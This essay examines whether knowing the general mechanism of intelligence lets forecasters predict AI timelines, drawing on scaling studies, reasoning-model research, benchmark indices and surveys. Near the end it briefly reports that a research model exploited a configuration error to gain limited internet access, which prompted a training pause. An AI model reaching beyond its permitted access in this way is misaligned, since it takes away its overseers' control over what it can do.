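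Like Cannell, Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it resembled the brain, thinks that most of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch by fairly simple general algorithms. But he thinks that nobody has discovered the cortex's algorithm, and that language models are a different and weaker kind of system. People can develop entirely new fields over years, learning as they go, while a language model does most of its learning before anyone uses it. He predicts that language models will level off before they can develop new fields in this way, and that once someone finds the missing algorithm, AI could go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly, on modest hardware.

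Cannell and Byrnes therefore draw opposite conclusions about current methods from nearly the same general account of the brain. Cannell treats the exact learning rule as a detail that engineers can replace with something equivalent, while Byrnes considers it the main thing those methods lack. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 do not settle the disagreement, because Byrnes can accept that language models will master many more tests before they level off, which makes his view hard to refute for now. A clearer test would be whether a model can keep building up expertise in a new field for months without further training by its developers.

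### What researchers think

Surveys suggest that many researchers have sided with the critics. In a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, only 17% of 480 researchers who work on language agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in their field. They had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree.

In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics. They answered before the jump in scores on ARC-AGI-2, and they may not have agreed on what counts as a current approach. Someone who thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning is a new approach could say that scaling would fail and still expect AGI within a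 few years.

Researchers' forecasts also change quickly. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, that date was 2060.

### What a handful of cases can show

This section covers forecasts that people remember because they were bold, influential or badly wrong. Nobody kept a list of everyone who claimed to know the general mechanism of intelligence, so the success rate of such forecasts is unknown. Some of the forecasts also share assumptions. Cannell and Cotra both estimated the brain's computing power and relied on hardware continuing to improve, so if one of them is wrong about the brain, the other probably is too.

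Even four independent failures would be weak evidence against the method. If half of such forecasts came true, all four would still fail about 6% of the time. So far, only Simon's 1957 predictions have clearly passed their deadline.

A single case can still refute a general claim. Chess shows that people can be right about the mechanism and wrong about the date, since Simon expected the event in ten years and it took 40. Cotra's report states its assumptions clearly and warns readers about the weakest one, yet it puts only a small probability on what later forecasters came to expect. Neither case shows how often such errors happen, or in which direction the next forecast will be wrong.

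The lesson people draw also depends on when and how they score the forecasts. In April 2020 Conversable Economist looked back at the 1957 lecture and suggested that leading AI experts tend to underestimate the field's difficulties. Cotra published her report later that year, and most of its critics now think she overestimated the difficulties. Alexander looks at the parts of her model and finds the outcome encouraging for forecasting, because correcting one or two numbers gives a reasonable date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* looks only at the date and calls the forecast bad. The two agree on nearly all the facts. Forecasters could have prevented much of the argument by saying beforehand which results would count against the mechanism and which only against the numbers.

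## The argument from a complete paradigm to a forecast, premise by premise

Forecasters who claim to know the general mechanism of intelligence seldom spell out how they get from the mechanism to a date. The following argument is a reconstruction. None of them has put it in exactly these words, but something like it seems to lie behind what Cannell and Amodei say:

1. Researchers know the general mechanism of human-level cognition, or of current progress in AI.
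2. What they don't yet know is detail.
3. These details do not affect whether or when a capability arrives.
4. Forecasters can project the mechanism's inputs, such as computing power and data.
5. So forecasters can predict progress.

The third premise matters most because it connects knowledge of a mechanism with a date. But whether it is plausible depends on what counts as the mechanism and what counts as detail in the first two premises.

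### Whether researchers know the mechanism

The "or" in the first premise joins knowledge of how a mind does what it does with knowledge of what makes AI models improve, and a forecaster needs only the second.

There is good evidence for the second kind. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to the computing power used in training, and the rest to advances shared across the field, developers' own methods, and peculiarities of individual models.

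The figure is uncertain because the comparison behind it probably exaggerates how much computing power grew. Its best early model is Llama 2 70B, which was well behind the frontier when it came out in July 2023. GPT-4 was already four months old by then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 126 points and Llama 2 70B 114 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

A critic can object that none of this concerns human-level cognition. Nobody knows how people learn so much from so little, or whether the current recipe includes whatever makes that possible. The forecaster can answer that a machine does not have to work like a brain. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without choosing its moves the way he did.

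This answer is right, but if the machine's mechanism need not resemble the brain's, the brain is weaker evidence that the machine's mechanism will be enough. The forecaster has to rely on what the recipe has produced so far and assume that it will produce the rest. Even Amodei told Patel that current methods may leave gaps. So the first premise is well supported for past progress on tests, but for human-level cognition it is still a how-possibly claim.

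### When an addition is a detail

If forecasters call every addition a detail once it has succeeded, the second premise can never be false, so it gives no information about the future. We need a way to decide whether an addition is a detail without knowing whether it succeeded.

One suggestion is that an addition is a detail if it adjusts something already in the recipe, such as the amount of data or the size of each training step. It is a new principle if it gives the system a source of improvement that the recipe lacked, and if the old recipe could not have matched the result at any affordable scale. The second condition is a matter of degree. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tests the related idea that the largest gains in efficiency came from innovations whose advantage depends on scale, rather than from many small tweaks, by comparing the transformer with an older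 architecture, the LSTM. A tweak that saves 20% of the computation at every scale looks like a detail, but an innovation that saves half in a small model and 99% in a large one can determine which models anyone can afford to build.

The best recent test case is the reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, usually on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

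There is a good case that this was a detail. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning combined three earlier findings: models do better when they write out intermediate steps, sampling several attempts and checking them helps, and researchers can train a model on its own successful reasoning.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning also changes surprisingly little of what a model writes. They tested a small model on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It solved 10.0% of them on a single attempt before reinforcement learning and 19.3% afterwards. They then had the original model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These insertions made up about 4% of the text, yet the mixture solved 18.4%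 of the problems, achieving 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Just forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%.

Changing 4% of the text can still be a large change, because in an answer of 6,200 tokens it means about 250 choices, and each one affects everything after it. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping the "Alright" and inserting the token that the original model ranked highest wherever the two models disagreed. This gave only 14.7%, so most of the later benefit came from tokens that the original model did not rank highest.

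The main argument that reasoning training is a new principle is the size of its gains. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that OpenAI would have needed roughly ten times as much computing power to get the same gains on mathematics and science tests by ordinary training. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the cost. Epoch AI thinks the gain was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on these tests, but calls its estimates highly uncertain. The estimates also include the benefit of letting the model write for longer, which accounted for about half the gain in one family of models.

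GPT-4.5 provides a rough check. OpenAI released it in February 2025, after o1, and probably trained it with more computing power than it used for o1. But OpenAI did not train it to reason in this way. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Epoch's index, five points below o1.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities it lacked. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a model both before and after training, and sorted them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that training mostly made the model favour some of the strategies it already had. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers.

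Those strategies may not be new. If the original model uses a strategy 5% of the time, the strategy has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Larger samples give mixed results. On most of the mathematics tests, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when each had 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, where the original rarely succeeded, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

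*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new capabilities by improving simple steps until the model can combine them. A hypothetical example shows why a new capability is hard to distinguish from improvement in old ones. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a model gets each right 60% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 1,024 attempts would usually all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem on more than a third of its attempts. Someone who tests only the whole problem would see a new skill, even though the model only got better at steps it could already do.

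Evidence from inside the models is also inconclusive. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that new attention heads emerge during this kind of training, but it also cites evidence that the training mostly activates or rearranges what a model already has.

The better reading depends on the question. Saying that a trained model uses familiar steps and chooses better among them may be enough to explain how it solves an AIME problem. But the training method looks like a new principle when the question is why models reached a given score when they did, because the older recipe would have needed about ten times the computing power. Forecasts depend on the question of timing, so a forecaster who called everything missing in 2023 a detail would have been wrong for that purpose, though right about how models solve problems.

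### From "at all" to "in 2027"

The third premise is that details affect neither whether nor when a capability arrives. These are separate questions, and a factor can be irrelevant to one but decisive for the other. We might explain why a system can learn to write programs by citing only its general architecture, a suitable objective and enough data. These don't explain why it reaches a certain standard in 2027 rather than 2035, because they would be the same in either case. An explanation of the date has to include whatever made progress that fast, which may be mostly details that the first explanation rightly omitted.

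We can put rough numbers on this with Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The best model in April 2024 was GPT-4 Turbo, with 127 points. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra 166. Starting from GPT-4 Turbo, the two rates give these dates:

| Score | At 8 points a year | At 15 points a year | Actual date |
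|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (GPT-5) | February 2027 | October 2025 | August 2025 |
| 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | February 2029 | November 2026 | September 2026 |

The second column is roughly what someone would have predicted in April 2024 by extending the earlier trend. The third column doesn't count as a successful forecast, because Epoch fitted the faster rate partly to these later models. Whatever changed in 2024 brought GPT-5's score forward by about 18 months and Astra's by more than two years. If the earlier trend would have reached 150 anyway, the change made no difference to whether models would ever reach it.

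It is less certain that reasoning models were the cause. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fits two straight lines to the logarithm of METR's time horizons thousands of times, each time leaving out a fifth of the data. The typical break between the lines is in April 2024, the same month as in Epoch's index and five months before o1-preview was released. One reader replied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was so good at software that people suspected developers were already using reinforcement learning without long chains of reasoning. Others pointed out that the date of such a break is usually unstable.

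Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids the problem by fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. On three of four measures, the two lines predicted later results better than any other curve it tried, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, a single line did best. Epoch AI also notes that developers made several changes within a few months, including letting models do more computation per answer. The faster improvement might therefore come from a combination of changes, but forecasters who left them all out as details would still have got the date wrong.

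Details can also decide whether a capability arrives at all. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on finding out which choices matter when reinforcement learning gets larger. They describe a training run by the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the share of problems the model solves after C hours of computation. R₀ is the share it solves at the start and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the computation it takes to get halfway there, and B determines how steep the curve is.

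Most of the choices tested, such as the order of the problems and how to average the errors, mainly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. But a few changed the ceiling itself, including the precision with which the computer stored numbers in the network's last layer. Using 32 bits raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, because with fewer bits the programs that generated answers computed slightly different probabilities from those that updated the weights.

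Suppose the model starts at 0.20 and we want it to reach 0.55. With a ceiling of 0.61, it gets there after 5.8 times C_mid if B is 1, or 2.4 times C_mid if B is 2, so a change in B affects only the date. With a ceiling of 0.52, it never gets there. The number of bits in the last layer seems like a minor detail, but here it determines whether the model reaches the target. In practice the failure would probably be temporary, because engineers look for such problems, but a forecaster would then have to estimate how long they take to find them.

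### Whether coarse variables screen off the details

Forecasters can reply that they don't need every detail if, once they know a coarse variable such as total computing power, the details wouldn't improve their prediction of the date. Many details also cancel out, since thousands of engineers try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work. This is the best defence of the third premise, and some evidence supports it.

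Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 hours of a training run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. Once they had the curve, they didn't need to know what the model was learning or how. However, each training recipe has its own curve, and they had to run the recipe to measure it. Cheng and colleagues found that such curves predict the rest of a run better for some training data and kinds of task than for others.

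Mertens and colleagues found that computing power accounts for most of the performance of the best models in their data, but for only 32% of the differences among all the models. After allowing for developer and release date, they found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their computing power as models at the 10th. So the details of how developers train a model still matter to its performance, even when its computing power is known.

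Whether this matters for dates depends on how fast the coarse variable, effective compute, grows. In Crox's comparison with Cotra's forecast, it grows 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a factor of 41 shifts the date by about 19 months. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the same factor would shift it by more than five years. To be wrong by the eight years between 2027 and 2035, a forecaster would have to misjudge the required effective compute by a factor of about 170 million at the faster rate, but only 256 at the slower one. Forecasters therefore need to know more about the details if growth slows, because the same error would shift the date further.

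A drawback of effective compute as a coarse variable is that researchers estimate how much a new method adds to it from how much the method improves models' performance. Once they have included the tenfold gain from reasoning training, effective compute will naturally fit the scores of reasoning models, but someone in 2023 could not have included that gain.

A fair test would use a variable that forecasters can measure before they see the results. They would record predictions for unreleased models, including some built by new methods, and check afterwards whether knowing the method would have improved the predictions. If not, the coarse variable screens off the method. Epoch AI's comparison of curves is close to such a test, with the release date as the coarse variable. Knowing whether a model was a reasoning model improved the predictions on three measures but not on the programming tasks,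 although the data for those tasks covered only about a year before reasoning models.

### Whether forecasters can project the inputs

The fourth premise is most plausible over a year or two. Amodei told Patel that it takes that long to build data centres and reserve the computing power in them, so current orders are good evidence of what developers will have next year. A cheap input is also easy to project. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* reports an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, when leading developers often spent tens of millions on ordinary training. Developers could afford more, which is partly why Ege Erdil of Epoch AI predicted that progress would accelerate in 2025. On Epoch's index, the best score rose by about 12 points between December 2024 and November 2025, which was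 faster than before 2024 but slower than during 2024.

The same arithmetic suggests that such growth cannot last. Khatri and colleagues report that for an early version of R1, reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much computation as ordinary training. A developer starting from that ratio can increase reinforcement learning 27-fold, making the two equal, without quite doubling the total computation. The next 27-fold increase would multiply the total by about 14. *METR time horizons now 10x year* guesses that reinforcement learning can keep growing at its recent pace for little more than another year. It also expects overall computing power to grow more slowly after about 2030, when further growth would cost trillions of dollars.

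Electricity sets a similar limit. Suppose a training run needs 200 megawatts, developers quadruple the computation every year, and chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year. After four years, a run would need about 13 gigawatts, roughly the output of 13 large nuclear reactors. Epoch AI notes that there also isn't enough text for ordinary training runs many orders of magnitude larger than those of 2025. Developers could have models generate more text, but that would probably change how performance scales. Reinforcement learning depends less on existing text, but it needs problems whose answers someone can check.

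The inputs also depend on the progress that forecasters want to predict. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic buys less computing power than his own hunch would justify, because the company could go bankrupt if its revenue grew a year later than expected. If models improve more slowly than investors hope, developers will have less money to build the next ones.

AI's contribution to AI research works in the other direction. Amodei guessed in February 2026 that coding models were speeding up the work by 15–20% overall, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. He also mentioned Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole job can get. If AI makes half of the research ten times as fast, the whole goes 1.8 times as fast, and even if that half took no time, the whole would only go twice as fast. A forecaster therefore has to predict which parts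 of research AI will take over and when, which is itself a forecast of capabilities.

Finally, people can decide to stop training. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its safety standards. In September it paused again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying this was 11 days after the pause began.

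These pauses were too short to matter much for a forecast in years. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, a model that arrives 11 days late is about 8% behind the trend. But nobody could have predicted the pauses from an account of how networks learn, and a government or a group of companies could impose a much longer one. Forecasters can reasonably make their predictions conditional, for example on no pause lasting more than three months, provided they state the condition when they report the date.

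### Complete enough for what

Much of the argument's appeal comes from using "complete" in three senses. An account can be complete enough to explain a capacity, to build a system that has it, or to predict when someone will build one, but none of these guarantees the others.

Being able to explain a system doesn't guarantee being able to build it. Researchers can explain how a barn owl uses delay lines to locate a mouse, but they can't make a barn owl. People can also build things they don't fully understand, as ARC's researchers did when they trained networks that they could only partly explain. Predicting when something will be built takes more than knowing how to build it. A construction company may have complete plans for a bridge and still not know when it will open, because that depends on money, permits and the weather. Someone who only watches how fast the company finishes its bridges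 might predict the opening date more accurately.

The reconstructed argument moves from a premise about explanation to a conclusion about timing by assuming that engineers will fill in the remaining details as they build. Engineers did this quickly for reasoning models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. But by then everyone knew that such a model was possible and roughly what it did, which nobody knew when making forecasts in 2022.

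### The sceptic's version

Sceptics often argue from the same kind of premise to the opposite conclusion. They say that current systems lack a principle, not just a detail, and that progress will therefore stall. This argument has to pass the same tests.

In 2024 the case for a plateau looked strong. GPT-4 Turbo scored only about 1.5 points higher on Epoch's index than the original GPT-4 had 13 months earlier, a gain smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. *Teaching AI to reason* reports that many people declared a plateau that year, while developers were already starting to train models to reason by reinforcement learning. By December o1 had scored 142, which was 15 points above GPT-4 Turbo. Sceptics who said that the methods of 2023 were missing something important were arguably right. But they were wrong to infer that progress would stop, because that also depended on how soon someone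 would supply what was missing.

A sceptic therefore has to justify a date as much as a forecaster does. "Models cannot learn on the job" may explain why they haven't replaced video editors, but it does not explain why that inability would last until 2035 rather than 2028. To explain that, the sceptic would have to argue that the missing principle is hard to find or expensive to use, and show that a machine needs it. Amodei thinks that models might rely on long texts instead, and that making room for these is an engineering problem rather than a research problem. He may be wrong, but the fact that people learn differently does not show that he is.

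Researchers filled the last gap quickly with reasoning models, but they already had most of the ingredients and could easily check answers in mathematics and programming. Their success does not show that they will fill the next gap as quickly. A sceptic who thinks the next gap concerns tasks that nobody can check automatically has a reason to expect it to take longer.

A better argument for a slowdown starts from computing power, an input to AI progress. Mertens and colleagues infer that if computing power drives progress at the frontier, progress there may slow significantly when computing power grows more slowly. This argument is based on the forecaster's own account of what drives progress, and it gives us a specific quantity to watch. It would fail if researchers found another method as valuable as reasoning training, so anyone who relies on it also has to estimate how often researchers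 find such methods.
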